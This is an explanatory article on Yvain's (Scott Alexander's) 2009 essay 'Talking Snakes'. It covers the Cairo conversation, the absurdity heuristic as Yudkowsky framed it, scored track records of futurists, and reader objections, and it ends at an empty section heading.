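# "Talking Snakes": Yvain's essay on rejecting beliefs because they sound absurd

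## The Cairo conversation and what Yvain concluded from it

"Talking Snakes: A Cautionary Tale" is a short essay that Scott Alexander posted on the website LessWrong on 13 March 2009, under the pen name Yvain. It is about the mistake of rejecting a belief just because it sounds ridiculous. Yvain describes how he stopped enjoying a joke against Christianity after a woman in a Cairo cafe dismissed evolution in much the same way, and he draws six lessons from the conversation. His only examples are religion and evolution, and he does not mention artificial intelligence.

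Alexander, who wrote as Yvain, later became widely known for the blogs Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten. In March 2009 he was an early contributor to LessWrong, a weeks-old group blog about how people reason and how they might reason better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, had founded it and brought over his older posts from another blog, Overcoming Bias. Its readers were arguing about religion at the time, and Yvain offered his story as a caution to them "as we discuss the logic or illogic of theism".

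Yvain assumed readers knew some terms. A heuristic is a quick rule of judgement that is often right. A bias is a systematic error, such as the one that comes from using a heuristic where it does not fit. The absurdity heuristic, which Yudkowsky had discussed in a 2007 post, means treating a claim as improbable because it clashes with what things of its kind are normally like. By this rule, a story with a talking snake is probably false because snakes do not normally talk. LessWrong's glossary entry *Absurdity Heuristic* lists both Yvain's essay and Yudkowsky's post.

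### The joke in *Religulous*

Yvain begins with Bill Maher, an American comedian and television host who interviews religious people and makes fun of their answers in his 2008 documentary *Religulous*. Yvain could not find the exact line he wanted, so he reconstructed it from memory. In his version, Maher says that Christians may have huge numbers and many scholarly defences of their faith, but in the end "they're adults who believe in a talking snake".

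He was probably thinking of Maher's interview with Mark Pryor, then a Democratic senator from Arkansas. Aleksi Kauppinen's transcript of the exchange, made for a thesis at the University of Turku, begins with Maher asking whether Pryor believes in evolution. Pryor says he doesn't know and thinks scientists are a little divided over some of the details, which Maher doubts. Maher then asks whether the story of Adam and Eve, with the garden and the talking snake, could really have happened five thousand years ago, and Pryor says it could. Maher loses patience. DeMarco's *Bill Maher Is Clever, But No Scholar* quotes him as worried that "people are running the country who think…who believe in a talking snake." Pryor answers, "You don't have to pass an IQ test to be in the Senate." There is a brief silence, and Pryor's face shows that he realizes what he has said.

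On the day the film opened, The Arkansas Project, a political blog in Pryor's home state, was already calling the clip famous. Its post, *Pryor*, also reported that the senator regretted taking part.

Maher's actual line was narrower than the one Yvain remembered. Maher was complaining about a lawmaker who had just granted that the literal story might be true. Yvain's version is about Christians in general, and it adds a concession from Maher that there are a great many of them, with a great many books. Still, Maher's interviews from that autumn suggest that Yvain got the attitude right. When the interviewer in Salon's *Bill Maher vs. the "talking snake"* (2008) suggested that a sophisticated theologian could argue his way out of any corner, Maher replied that anyone defending the Christian story comes out sounding ridiculous, "no matter how intelligent you are". In McNeely's *Bill Maher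 and Larry Charles talk to us about religion*, he calls an adult who still believes such things "a rube". In Interview's *Bill Maher*, he described laughter as "sort of a natural truth detector", which is a clear statement of the absurdity heuristic.

Yvain admits that he did this too. He had read about the heuristic and knew that it didn't justify rejecting whatever seems silly, but the joke still worked on him: "After all...a talking snake?"

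### In the cafe

A conversation with a young Muslim woman in Cairo changed Yvain's mind. He let slip that he was an atheist, and she seemed curious to know why. It is hard to pick one reason on the spot, and he had been reading about contradictions in the Bible, so he mentioned the errors, atrocities and contradictions in all the holy books.

"Oh, thank goodness it's that," she said. She had been afraid he was one of those crazies who think monkeys turned into humans.

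Yvain admitted, with a lot of hedging, that he might think something of the sort. She looked shocked, and he was sure the shock was genuine. He supposes he may have been the first believer in evolution she had met in person. She could calmly accept atheism and an attack on scripture, but not this. She told him that monkeys do not change into humans and asked what on earth made him think they could.

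By his own account, Yvain defended evolution poorly. He said the process was rather complicated, and more like a gradual change over eons than like Optimus Prime, the toy and cartoon robot that folds itself into a truck. He recommended some books that would explain it better than he could. She answered that she respected him as a person, but that no book could possibly convince her that monkeys have human babies. She said people like him were too ready to swallow absurdities because they were atheists, and because admitting that Allah was greater than themselves would hurt their self-esteem.

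Yvain writes that he cannot see what she did differently from Maher. Both heard a statement that sounded too crazy to be worth arguing with. They knew that a large group of people found it plausible and had defended it at length, but decided it was too absurd for those defences to merit a closer look. Both also discounted the believers on the grounds that they had to be biased.

Yvain's conclusion fits the woman in Cairo closely, since she explicitly refused the books. It fits Maher less neatly. The Salon interviewer complained that no serious theologian gets more than a second or two of the film, and Kauppinen observes that Maher keeps putting theological puzzles to ordinary churchgoers rather than to scholars. Yet Maher did look into the subject to some extent. He interviewed Francis Collins, the geneticist and Christian, and spent some time with a Vatican priest, Reginald Foster, who cheerfully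 agreed that the Bible stories are just stories. But he also told Salon that a person who could make the Christian case sound reasonable "just doesn't exist", which suggests he thought he already knew what a search would find. He explained why so many people fail to notice how silly the story is by saying, "We're just used to it."

The comparison works on LessWrong's readers because nearly all of them think the woman was wrong. She reasoned the same way as Maher, with the same confidence, and reached a false conclusion about where humans come from. If that reasoning can lead to a false conclusion, then using it to conclude that Christianity is false is no achievement, even if Christianity is false. Yvain's argument doesn't require Genesis and evolution to be equally well supported, or the two summaries to be equally fair to the people they describe, and he claims neither. Readers who object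 that they are not equal can make that case on other grounds.

*Religulous* itself contains a near-copy of the woman's complaint. Ken Ham, the founder of the Creation Museum in Kentucky, says that a Christian who accepts evolution has a problem, because woman would then have to come from an ape-woman. The film cuts to a man kissing an ape in *Planet of the Apes*. Charles was publicising the film with a statement, which SlashFilm's *Religulous Movie Trailer* printed in full, about a "very buff old God that lives in space", a woman made from a rib, and a talking snake whose trick brings a curse on everyone. Both men gave bare summaries, one-line reports of a belief without the reasons and setting that make it intelligible.

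Yvain's conclusions are about what the listener should do. A reader can reasonably infer from the story that any belief, even a true one, sounds ridiculous when reduced to one line, but Yvain never says this. Charles knew the long version of Genesis and cut it down to get a laugh, whereas the woman was sincerely describing what she took evolution to be. As far as she knew, there was no longer version. If she was at fault, it was for refusing to find out more.

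### The six lessons

Yvain sets his conclusions out as a list, in a sentence or two each.

Yvain opens with "The absurdity heuristic doesn't work very well." If so, people shouldn't reject a belief just because it feels absurd, though the feeling can still prompt them to question it. As a claim about how often the heuristic fails, this goes well past his evidence, which is one conversation. A single failure shows that the heuristic can fail, but not how often it fails compared with how often people use it to correctly dismiss nonsense. The LessWrong glossary entry calls the heuristic "normally very useful".

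He then adds that this holds "Even on things that sound really, really absurd." This rules out an exception for claims that seem too wild to deserve the ordinary caution. The woman had made that exception for evolution, which seemed so mad to her that she had dreaded hearing it from a man whose atheism she could accept. How absurd a claim sounds depends heavily on what the hearer already knows, and she knew almost nothing about evolution.

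The essay's main practical lesson is that if a large number of intelligent people believe something, it deserves your attention. Once you have studied it on its own terms, Yvain writes, you have "a right to reject it," though you could still be wrong. People who remember the essay as a plea for open-mindedness tend to forget that he expects readers to go on rejecting such beliefs, as long as they study them first.

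The duty to pay attention applies only when the believers are both numerous and intelligent, so the rule doesn't require listening to a lone eccentric, though it doesn't forbid it. It also doesn't require agreement or even respect. To study a belief "on its own terms" presumably means to consider it as its better defenders hold it, along with their reasons. The woman would have had to open one of the books, and Maher would have had to read some theology before announcing that nobody could make the case. Yvain doesn't say how much study is enough, or what to do when there are more such beliefs than anyone has time to study, and these are real gaps in a rule that people are supposed to live by.

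Yvain then turns to explanations of why the other side believes what it does. He warns that even a good reason for thinking that people are biased towards a silly idea "may still be false." The woman's theory about wounded self-esteem is tidy, but most people who accept evolution would not recognise themselves in it. A critic may still suspect bias and say so, but should not treat the suspicion as settled and use it to dismiss the believers' testimony. The essay does not make the stronger point that even a correct account of someone's motives leaves open whether the belief is true, since a person can believe in evolution out of vanity and still be right.

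Yvain concludes that if someone cannot explain within twenty minutes at a cafe why a thing is not stupid, that does not make it stupid. It just means that the thing is complicated or that the person is bad at explaining. By his account, both were true of him and evolution that day. The woman was within her rights to leave unconvinced, but she was wrong to count his poor explanation against evolution. Yvain's wording is a bit too generous, because it leaves out the possibility that nobody can explain the thing because it really is stupid. A failed explanation is perhaps weak evidence against a belief, but it is nowhere near enough to settle the matter.

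The list ends with the line "There is no royal road," which Yvain does not explain. It comes from an ancient anecdote in which King Ptolemy asked Euclid whether there was a quicker way to learn geometry than studying the *Elements*. Euclid replied that there was no royal road to geometry, meaning that even a king had to work through the proofs. Yvain applies this to deciding what to believe. Neither ridicule nor a clever diagnosis of the people who hold a view can replace the work of examining it, and atheists, intelligent people and regular readers of a rationality website have to do that work too.

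### The closing note

Yvain evidently expected readers to take the essay for a defence of religion, because he ends with a note to those "prone to fundamental attribution errors". In psychology, this error is the habit of explaining what people do by their character or convictions when their circumstances would explain it better. Here the error would be to infer that Yvain must believe in God because he criticises an argument against God.

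Yvain writes that theism is wrong and that he thinks one can demonstrate this on logical grounds. He counts the nonexistence of talking snakes as evidence against theism and says one can work it into a general argument. He does not spell that argument out, but presumably it would be that a tradition whose scripture reports a talking snake loses some credibility when nobody ever meets one, and that this loss must be weighed with all the other evidence. He objects to going straight from the silliness of talking snakes to the falsehood of theism. He says it embarrasses him when atheists do this and intelligent religious people call them on it.

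## When a sense of absurdity is a good guide and when it misleads

Yvain took the idea of the absurdity heuristic from Yudkowsky's *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, published eighteen months earlier, in September 2007. Yvain says flatly that the heuristic doesn't work very well, but Yudkowsky is more careful. He accepts that it is right about most things and asks whether anyone can tell in advance where it will fail.

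### Judging by resemblance

Yudkowsky started from the representativeness heuristic, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in the early 1970s. People who use it judge how likely something is to belong to a class by how closely it resembles a typical member. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's examples, a man called Steve is shy, tidy and fond of detail, and people guess his occupation from a list that includes farmer and librarian. They tend to favour librarian, because Steve sounds like one. But farmers far outnumber librarians, so there may well be more shy, tidy farmers than shy, tidy librarians. Steve's manner is evidence about his job, and the mistake is to ignore how common each job is.

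Yudkowsky suggested that the absurdity heuristic may be the reverse of this. The less an event resembles what its supposed cause normally produces, the less probable people think it is. His examples are an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, "machines thinking" and dead people coming back to life. Three of these conflict with well-tested physics or biology, while thinking machines were merely unfamiliar. People can't tell the two kinds apart by how absurd they feel.

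Yudkowsky also suspected that people react more strongly when a plan depends on the absurd thing, or when somebody may be cheating them. A man who reports seeing a little blue man in the street is only peculiar, but he is much more alarming if he means to jump off a cliff because the little blue man will catch him. Yudkowsky was thinking of forecasts of future technology, because he had noticed that people were especially vehement in calling them absurd.

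All of this still seems to be his conjecture. The absurdity heuristic is not one of Kahneman and Tversky's standard heuristics, and psychologists do not appear to have tested it under that name. The nearest tested idea comes from research on how children decide what is possible. *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* discusses the explanation that children compare an event with events they already know about. In its experiments, children gave similar answers about what could happen and what had happened, although they were somewhat readier to say that a person could have a pet peacock than that anyone ever had. Judging by resemblance would produce that pattern, but so might searching for something that could cause the event. Experiments on children are also weak evidence about how adults judge what could happen in the next fifty years.

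### When the heuristic becomes a bias

Most objects do not fall upward, so expecting that they never will is a good rule, but it fails for helium balloons. Yudkowsky describes three circumstances in which such failures turn the absurdity heuristic into an absurdity bias.

The balloon illustrates the first case, in which people know the laws behind what they see. Anyone who understands why things fall can work out that a balloon lighter than the air it displaces will rise, and how fast. That calculation should completely override the sense that a rising balloon is absurd, but Yudkowsky says people may struggle to take a mere calculation seriously until they see the balloon go up.

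His historical example is the American radio inventor Lee de Forest. Prosecutors accused de Forest of fraud for selling shares on the promise that radio would soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic. In the charge, as Yudkowsky quotes it, they called his statements "absurd and deliberately misleading". In 1915 AT&T engineers sent speech from Arlington, Virginia, to the Eiffel Tower, using vacuum tubes developed from de Forest's invention. Futility Closet's *Collared* (2008) wrongly says that de Forest made the transmission himself.

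The case is more complicated than either version suggests. The Atlanta Constitution (1912) reported that the indictment also accused the defendants of pretending that their companies were paying dividends out of commercial profits. That would be ordinary fraud even if the radio worked well. According to a photograph caption at Calisphere, an online archive, the court acquitted de Forest and convicted several of his business partners.

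The known laws of physics did not clearly support his promise either. Marconi's company had been sending telegraph messages across the Atlantic by radio since 1907, which was a good reason to take the promise seriously. But physicists had expected radio waves to travel in straight lines out into space instead of following the curve of the Earth, and they did not yet properly understand the layer of the upper atmosphere that sends the waves back down. A calculation should override appearances only when it includes everything that matters, and no calculation could yet fully account for that layer.

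Yudkowsky's second case extends the first from physical laws to abstract evidence of any kind. His example is the finding that extra spending on medicine, beyond what people already receive, has no net effect on health. This sounds absurd because medicine cures people. He names no studies, but he probably had in mind the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which randomly assigned American families to more or less generous insurance in the 1970s. Families with free care used considerably more of it but, on average, ended up little healthier.

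Later experiments make "zero" hard to defend. When Oregon allocated places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme, by lottery in 2008, researchers found less depression after about two years but no clear improvement in blood pressure or cholesterol. Jacob Goldin, Ithai Lurie and Janet McCubbin studied letters that the US tax authority had sent to randomly selected households that had paid a penalty for being uninsured. They reported in 2021 that the letters led more people to get insurance and reduced deaths among the middle-aged. Insurance is only a stand-in for spending, so this doesn't settle the matter. Someone who dismissed the claim as absurd in 2007 may still have ended up nearer the truth than someone who accepted it, but ignoring the studies then available because of how their conclusion sounded would have been the bias Yudkowsky meant.

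In the third case, the heuristic fails even when nobody has a better alternative. It relies on what things are normally like, and that changes over a long enough period. Yudkowsky says the future is "unstable in its surface rules over fifty-year intervals" and so usually looks absurd from the present. One reader objected that he had assumed an answer to the question of which features of the world stay stable and for how long. The objection is fair, since telephones changed beyond recognition in the fifty years before 2007 while people went on sleeping in beds, marrying and paying taxes.

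A person can also consistently doubt each strange forecast and still expect the future to be strange. Suppose 100 strange developments each have an independent 3% chance of happening. Someone who bets against all of them can expect to win about 97 of the bets, but there is a 95% chance that at least one will happen.

Yudkowsky still thought some things were impossible. He writes that none of the 20th-century events that would have seemed absurd in the 19th century broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. A reader pointed out that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version of the law. Physicists kept the law by following Einstein and counting mass as a form of energy. Yudkowsky's claim holds for the revised law, but a Victorian who applied the 1850 version would have wrongly ruled out nuclear power.

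### Worse than "I don't know"?

Yudkowsky's boldest claim in the post is that people who cried "Absurd!" over the last few centuries would have predicted the future better by admitting ignorance. He writes that the absurdity heuristic has "done worse than maximum entropy" over that period. Maximum entropy here means spreading probability evenly over the possibilities, which on a yes-or-no question means saying 50%.

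A commenter replied that the sample was self-selected. The heuristic naturally has a terrible record on things that sounded absurd a century ago and then happened, but it probably does rather well on all the predictions that people made in 1900. Another reader recalled Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but "they also laughed at Bozo the Clown."

Who is right depends on how often absurd-sounding claims come true and on how firmly people reject them. The logarithmic score, a standard way to grade probabilities, shows how the two interact. For each claim, the forecaster pays a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Saying 50% costs 0.69 every time. Saying 1% costs 0.01 if the claim is false and 4.61 if it is true. If a fraction *p* of the claims come true, the two policies cost the same on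 average when

4.61*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*) = 0.69

which gives a *p* of about 15%. Someone who says 1% to every absurd claim does worse than someone who admits ignorance only if more than about 15% of the claims come true. For someone who says 0.1%, the threshold falls to about 10%. The table gives the total penalty on a hundred such claims, and lower is better.

| Claims that come true, out of 100 | Say 50% | Say 10% | Say 1% | Say 0.1% |
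|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.3 | 12.7 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 69.3 | 21.5 | 24.0 | 34.6 |
| 10 | 69.3 | 32.5 | 47.0 | 69.2 |
| 15 | 69.3 | 43.5 | 69.9 | 103.7 |
| 20 | 69.3 | 54.5 | 92.9 | 138.2 |

Answering 10% does better than admitting ignorance in every row, and would until about 27 of the hundred claims came true. A person can therefore benefit from treating absurdity as evidence against a claim, provided they don't treat it as proof.

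The commenter who had raised the objection reached a similar view by separating two meanings of "absurd". It can mean that a claim lacks surface plausibility, or, when someone shouts "Absurd!", that its probability is below one in a hundred or one in a thousand. The commenter thought a lack of surface plausibility must count for something, since otherwise it would be a mistake to lower one's estimate even slightly, but that it could never by itself justify so low a probability for a claim about the distant future. That seems right, and it keeps most of what Yudkowsky wanted.

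Treating the future as a set of yes-or-no questions does simplify Yudkowsky's claim. Suppose something could turn out in a hundred ways, ten ordinary and ninety absurd. Someone completely ignorant would give each a 1% chance, so the absurd ones would total 90%. Someone who gives the absurd outcomes 1% in total, and splits the other 99% evenly among the ordinary ones, does worse than the ignorant person only if an absurd outcome happens more than about a third of the time. That threshold depends on how one divides the possibilities, which Yudkowsky doesn't specify. He also writes that the heuristic "ruled out" what actually happened. Taken literally, that means a probability of zero. The penalty for a single mistake is then infinite, so he wins the argument without looking at any history.

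### What old forecasts can show

It is sensible to count how many past predictions came true. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether people are hopeless at long-range prediction, as critics of his AI forecasts had suggested. He commissioned a small consultancy, Arb Research, to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He picked them because they were the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions.

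According to Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, the team searched 475 files, about a third of the nonfiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, and excluded their fiction. They marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Among predictions made at least thirty years ahead, excluding the ambiguous ones, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. On predictions rated 4 or 5 for difficulty, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

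In total, 25 of the 62 difficult predictions came true, or 40%, which is far above the 15% threshold. A sceptic who had given each of them a 1% chance would have done much worse than someone who had given each a 50% chance. Heinlein is the exception, because only one of his seventeen came true and the sceptic would have done better.

But the raters were judging difficulty, decades later, by how far a prediction had departed from the expectations of its time, and their ratings don't follow how absurd it sounds. In the Clarke spreadsheet, Arb gave the lowest difficulty to an "antideath hormone therapy" that a patient starts at 92, and a 2 to what seems to be a flying car. A dull claim that space exploration would make no tangible progress between 1973 and 1993 got a 4. Whether a prediction came true is also partly a matter of judgment. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language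 model rescore one of Asimov's articles, and it agreed with Arb on seven of ten matched predictions.

Other reviewers have been much harsher. Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu* shared a review in which the programmer Dan Luu argues, against Karnofsky and Arb, that futurists have a bad record overall. Luu worked from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and judged their predictions by what they had literally written. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil got 4 of 59 right, or 7%, and the physicist Michio Kaku got about 3% right. Most of Kurzweil's correct predictions were unremarkable, such as the absence of a giant economic collapse. At these rates, giving every prediction a 1% chance would be more accurate than giving each a 50% chance. In *Disappointment in the Future* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 were "not looking good", though they still had time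 to come true.

Luu also complains that Karnofsky's percentages leave out near misses, which are still misses. This matters less than it might, because the Big Three still got 25 of 74 difficult predictions right, or 34%, if every ambiguous case counts as a failure. The reviewers differ more in whose forecasts they chose and how literally they read them.

Believers can fail the same test by being too confident that predictions will come true. In 2002, Richard Albright scored a list of a hundred technology forecasts from Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*, a founding work of professional futurism, and found about 45% of them accurate. Luke Muehlhauser, who discussed the scoring for Open Philanthropy, took Kahn and Wiener to have been 90 to 95% confident. If so, their total penalty would be between 131 and 167, against 69 for someone who said "I don't know" to all hundred.

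None of these reviewers recorded how absurd the forecasts sounded when they were new, so their figures can't settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and his commenters. They also scored only forecasts that well-known writers chose to publish. That leaves out cranks, whose forecasts would presumably lower the success rate, and surprises that nobody predicted, which Yudkowsky had most reason to care about.

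## What a bare summary hides, and how far the essay's lesson holds

The people who scored the futurists could read what Clarke and Kurzweil had written, but the woman in Cairo was judging evolution by a phrase. Her shock's value as evidence depends on how accurately that phrase described what biologists believe.

### A false report, a bare one and a fair one

Her final version, that monkeys have human babies, was false. It leaves out the slow change of whole populations, the small inherited differences and the enormous stretch of time. It also adds a sudden birth that would contradict evolutionary theory if it happened. Her earlier version, that monkeys transformed into humans, was closer to the truth. Humans and the monkeys of Africa and Asia share an ancestor that lived roughly 25 to 30 million years ago, and most people would have called it a monkey. Everyday Arabic adds to the confusion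 because it doesn't clearly distinguish monkeys from apes, according to Egypt Independent's *Perceptions of Darwin’s theory*.

"A snake talked" is an accurate but bare summary of the third chapter of Genesis. It omits the God who made the snake, the common Christian belief that Satan was speaking through it, and the point of the story, which is to explain how sin came into the world. It also leaves out that many Christians don't take the story literally. One of Yvain's commenters pointed out that the Vatican's catechism treats the chapter as figurative language about a real event.

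In a fair summary of evolution, offspring differ slightly from their parents, some differences help them survive and breed, and over millions of years these changes turned one population of ape-like animals into several, including chimpanzees and people. The evidence includes fossils and the genetic quirks that humans share with other apes. Even this summary leaves out nearly all the evidence, and it still sounds strange to anyone who has only seen animals produce their own kind.

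Another commenter illustrated the trouble with bare summaries by inventing two aliens, Thahg and Zog. Thahg shows Zog a pocket watch and says a human made it. Zog asks what a human is, and Thahg answers that it is a featherless biped from Earth. The only Earth biped Zog can think of is the chicken, so he laughs at the idea of a plucked chicken making watches. Thahg's description is correct, and it sounds absurd to Zog only because he assumes the biped is a chicken.

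### What the feeling is worth

A likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the evidence is that the claim sounds absurd. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose someone gives an unfamiliar doctrine a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4, and then hears a fair account of it. Suppose also that, when fairly described, a true doctrine has a 10% chance of sounding absurd to them and a false one has a 60% chance. If the doctrine sounds absurd, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.6, or one sixth, so the odds that it is true fall to 1 to 24, a probability of 4%.

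Now suppose they hear only a bare summary. Nearly everything sounds absurd in that form, so the probability that the doctrine sounds absurd is 0.9 if it is true and 0.95 if it is false. The ratio is about 0.95, so the probability that the doctrine is true falls only from 20% to about 19%. The table shows the results for a hundred such doctrines, twenty of them true.

| How the person hears of them | Sound absurd | Don't sound absurd |
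|---|---|---|
| Fair account | 2 true, 48 false | 18 true, 32 false |
| Bare summary | 18 true, 76 false | 2 true, 4 false |

If a summary misstates a theory, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The claim that monkeys give birth to humans would have sounded just as absurd to the woman whether or not evolution was true, so her reaction was not evidence for or against evolution.

None of this makes the doctrine more likely to be true. Someone who realizes that their laughter wasn't evidence against it should return to their earlier estimate of about 20%, not go up to 50%. Similarly, an atheist who gives up the snake joke because it is a bad argument has no new reason to believe in God.

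The feeling that a claim is absurd may also give less new information than it seems to. One commenter observed that ordinary people believe invisible creatures cause disease and a carload of uranium can destroy a city, because scientists say so. He argued that evolution is no stranger than that, and that people call it absurd because it contradicts their religion. If he is right, anyone who considers evolution less likely because it sounds absurd is counting their religious objection twice.

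### Who believes in the snake

Many of Yvain's readers complained that his two cases aren't alike. The woman was mocking something that no educated believer in evolution thinks, while Maher was mocking something that many Christians do think.

They were right about the Christians. *Fewer in U.S. Now See Bible as Literal Word of God* (Gallup, 2022) found that 20% of American adults took the Bible literally, a record low. Among Christians, 25% took it literally and 58% called it inspired but not literal throughout. *The State of Theology* (2025), a survey of more than 3,000 adults by the Christian polling organisation Lifeway Research, found that 49% thought the Bible completely accurate in all it teaches, and 48% thought it contained helpful ancient myths but was not literally true.

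Only an older poll, Barna's *Americans Express Their Views of the Virgin Birth of Christ*, asked about the snake itself. It found that 56% of adults accepted as literally true that the devil, disguised as a serpent, tempted Eve. The poll's age may explain some of the gap between 20% and 56%, but the questions also differ. A person can accept this story without accepting every word of the Bible, and Barna's question mentioned the devil, which a bare summary leaves out.

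Figures for Egypt are fewer and older. Hameed (2008), in *Science*, reported that 8% of 786 Egyptians surveyed between 1996 and 2003 thought Darwin's theory true or probably true. More than half said it could not possibly be true, according to Egypt Independent. The respondents were probably not typical Egyptians. Why Evolution Is True's *Pew report on Muslim world paints a distressing picture* (2013) quotes a description of what appears to be the same study, in which only about 30% of each sample came from the general public. The rest were highly educated or active in religious organisations.

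Many others had never heard of the theory. NCSE's *Opinions on evolution from ten countries* describes a survey that included Egypt and took place in April and May 2009, just after Yvain's essay. Reports disagree on the share of Egyptians who had never heard of Darwin. Egypt Independent put it at almost 40%, while another account put it at 62%.

The woman's reaction was evidently not unusual. *Nicole Cronin on Religious Tenacity in Egypt* describes a classroom at an elite Cairo college in 2008 where the topic of human evolution set off angry whispering in two languages. Her misunderstanding was common too. Saouma BouJaoude, who studies science education at the American University of Beirut, has repeatedly found students in the region who reject evolution because they think it means humans came from monkeys.

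Hameed warned that the answers depend heavily on what people take evolution to be, since many equate it with atheism. Chapman University's *Panel explores Islamic views of biological evolution* (2011) describes how researchers on the panel tested something close to this, with more than 5,000 questionnaires in Egypt, four other countries and Muslim communities in Canada. Most respondents agreed that fossils show life beginning billions of years ago and changing over time, but more of them rejected a similar question that mentioned "Darwin's theory of evolution". The researchers suspected that Darwin's name recalled British imperialism. So a label, like a bad summary, can lead people to reject an idea they might otherwise accept.

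One commenter defended Yvain by arguing that if only leading biologists count for evolution, then only leading theologians should count for Christianity, and many of them read Genesis figuratively. But some leading theologians take the serpent literally, while no biologist of any standing defends the monkey story. Another reader quoted the evangelical theologian Wayne Grudem, who holds that Satan spoke through a real, physical serpent.

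The two cases differ because Maher's joke has some force, though only against Christians who take Genesis as history, whereas the woman's complaint has none against anyone who understands evolution. But the joke as Yvain remembered it was about Christians in general, so this difference doesn't justify it. Alexander later helped popularise the term "weak man" for this move, in which someone treats a bad argument held only by some unrepresentative opponents as the view of them all.

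### Other objections from the comments

Some readers thought people should argue about God rather than the snake, because if a God exists who made the world and works miracles, a talking snake poses no extra difficulty. On this view, mocking the snake is like mocking human evolution without discussing inheritance or the age of the Earth.

A simple calculation supports them. Suppose an atheist thinks there is a 5% chance that the God of Genesis exists, and is sure that the snake spoke if God exists and didn't otherwise. The atheist must then also give the talking snake a 5% chance. That figure is low only because the atheist doubts God exists, so it can't be a further reason for the doubt.

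But one commenter drew a better argument from the talking snake. Genesis introduces the serpent as the cleverest of the animals, and God punishes it as an animal, by making it crawl. The chapter never mentions the devil. Whoever first told the story apparently saw nothing odd in a snake that talked by nature, although a snake has no room for the brain it would need. The snake is therefore some evidence against the story as history, even for a reader who accepts that miracles can happen. This is a good argument, but it requires a paragraph of explanation and some knowledge of Genesis, which Maher's joke doesn't provide.

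A blunter objection was that the heuristic works well, because almost every possible absurd claim is false. Someone replied that almost every possible non-absurd claim is false too. For example, "the cafe sold exactly 412 coffees that day" sounds ordinary but is almost certainly wrong. Someone else agreed, and said the objector would need to show that, among the claims a person is likely to meet, the ratio of false to true is much higher for the absurd ones than for the rest.

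In the invented example, fair accounts pass that test easily. Among the doctrines that sound absurd, there are 24 false ones for each true one, compared with fewer than two among the others. With bare summaries, the ratios are about 4 to 1 and 2 to 1. Most of the absurd-sounding doctrines are false with both kinds of account, so that fact doesn't show that the feeling of absurdity is much use.

The words "likely to meet" also matter, because hardly anyone meets claims at random. One reader compared Christianity with the theory that Barack Obama is a mammoth, which nobody believes and a five-year-old could refute with two pictures. A claim that many people believe is probably not so obviously false, which is a reason to look into it before rejecting it.

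The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has time to study everything. A commenter suggested that the effort a person owes a strange claim should depend on the other evidence that it isn't absurd. Evolution deserves a good deal of effort because the great majority of biologists accept it, including many whose scriptures seem to contradict it. Another commenter replied that people may stop looking at any point, provided they remember that they stopped. The woman could have said that evolution still sounded absurd to her but that she hadn't yet given it a proper chance. That would have required no further study, and it wouldn't have implied that she had examined evolution and found it false.

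### Arguments too good to trust

Yvain expected people to study a belief before rejecting it, which assumes that study brings them closer to the truth. Alexander had serious doubts about this by January 2013, when he posted *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* on his LiveJournal. In it he describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around the idea that Venus had once been a comet. Velikovsky seemed obviously right until Alexander read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he felt stupid for having believed him. The replies to the rebuttals then won him back, and he felt silly for having doubted Velikovsky.

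He escaped by reading other cranks, several of whom were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky. Their theories contradicted one another, so at least some of the arguments that had convinced him had to be wrong. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors. If someone shows him a brilliant new argument about the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but refuse to change his mind.

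He defends this with the same reasoning as the likelihood example. If gifted cranks can make false arguments in a field sound as convincing as true ones, then "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way", and he should keep the opinion he started with. Similarly, a bare summary provides no evidence because it makes true and false beliefs sound equally silly.

Alexander applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. But he thinks most people are right to apply it far more widely and refuse to let anyone talk them into a belief that sounds "weird". The woman in Cairo did nearly the same thing. Alexander also sees a weakness in the wider policy, since in some circles the weird belief is that astrology doesn't work.

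So it matters whom a person trusts instead of their own judgement. Hameed notes that the science academies of 14 Muslim countries, including Egypt, had signed a statement supporting the teaching of evolution, human evolution included. If the woman had deferred to them, she would have reached the right answer without studying the subject. But the authorities she was more likely to meet would have led her to the wrong one. A biology teacher told Egypt Independent that she teaches evolution but tells her pupils not to believe it, at least about humans.

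Several readers of the LiveJournal post thought Alexander had given up too early. One said that judging strange claims isn't so hard. She checks Wikipedia and reads one scholarly paper, and if she is still unsure and interested, she reads several more and asks experts. Someone answered that he knew scientists with doctorates who sounded just as confident and thought global warming was a hoax. Another reader had found that it does eventually become clear who is right about creationism. Alexander replied that this was a special case, because he had never been at risk of believing the creationists and experts had rebutted them point by point. Historians rarely do that for pseudohistory.

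When he republished the essay in 2019 on his later blog, Slate Star Codex, he kept his praise for people who never learn this helplessness. He writes that they are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. In an Astral Codex Ten post about conspiracy theories, he adds that people who easily dismiss such theories often rely on a bias strong enough to make them reject true theories too.

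### Alexander and the very long skyscraper

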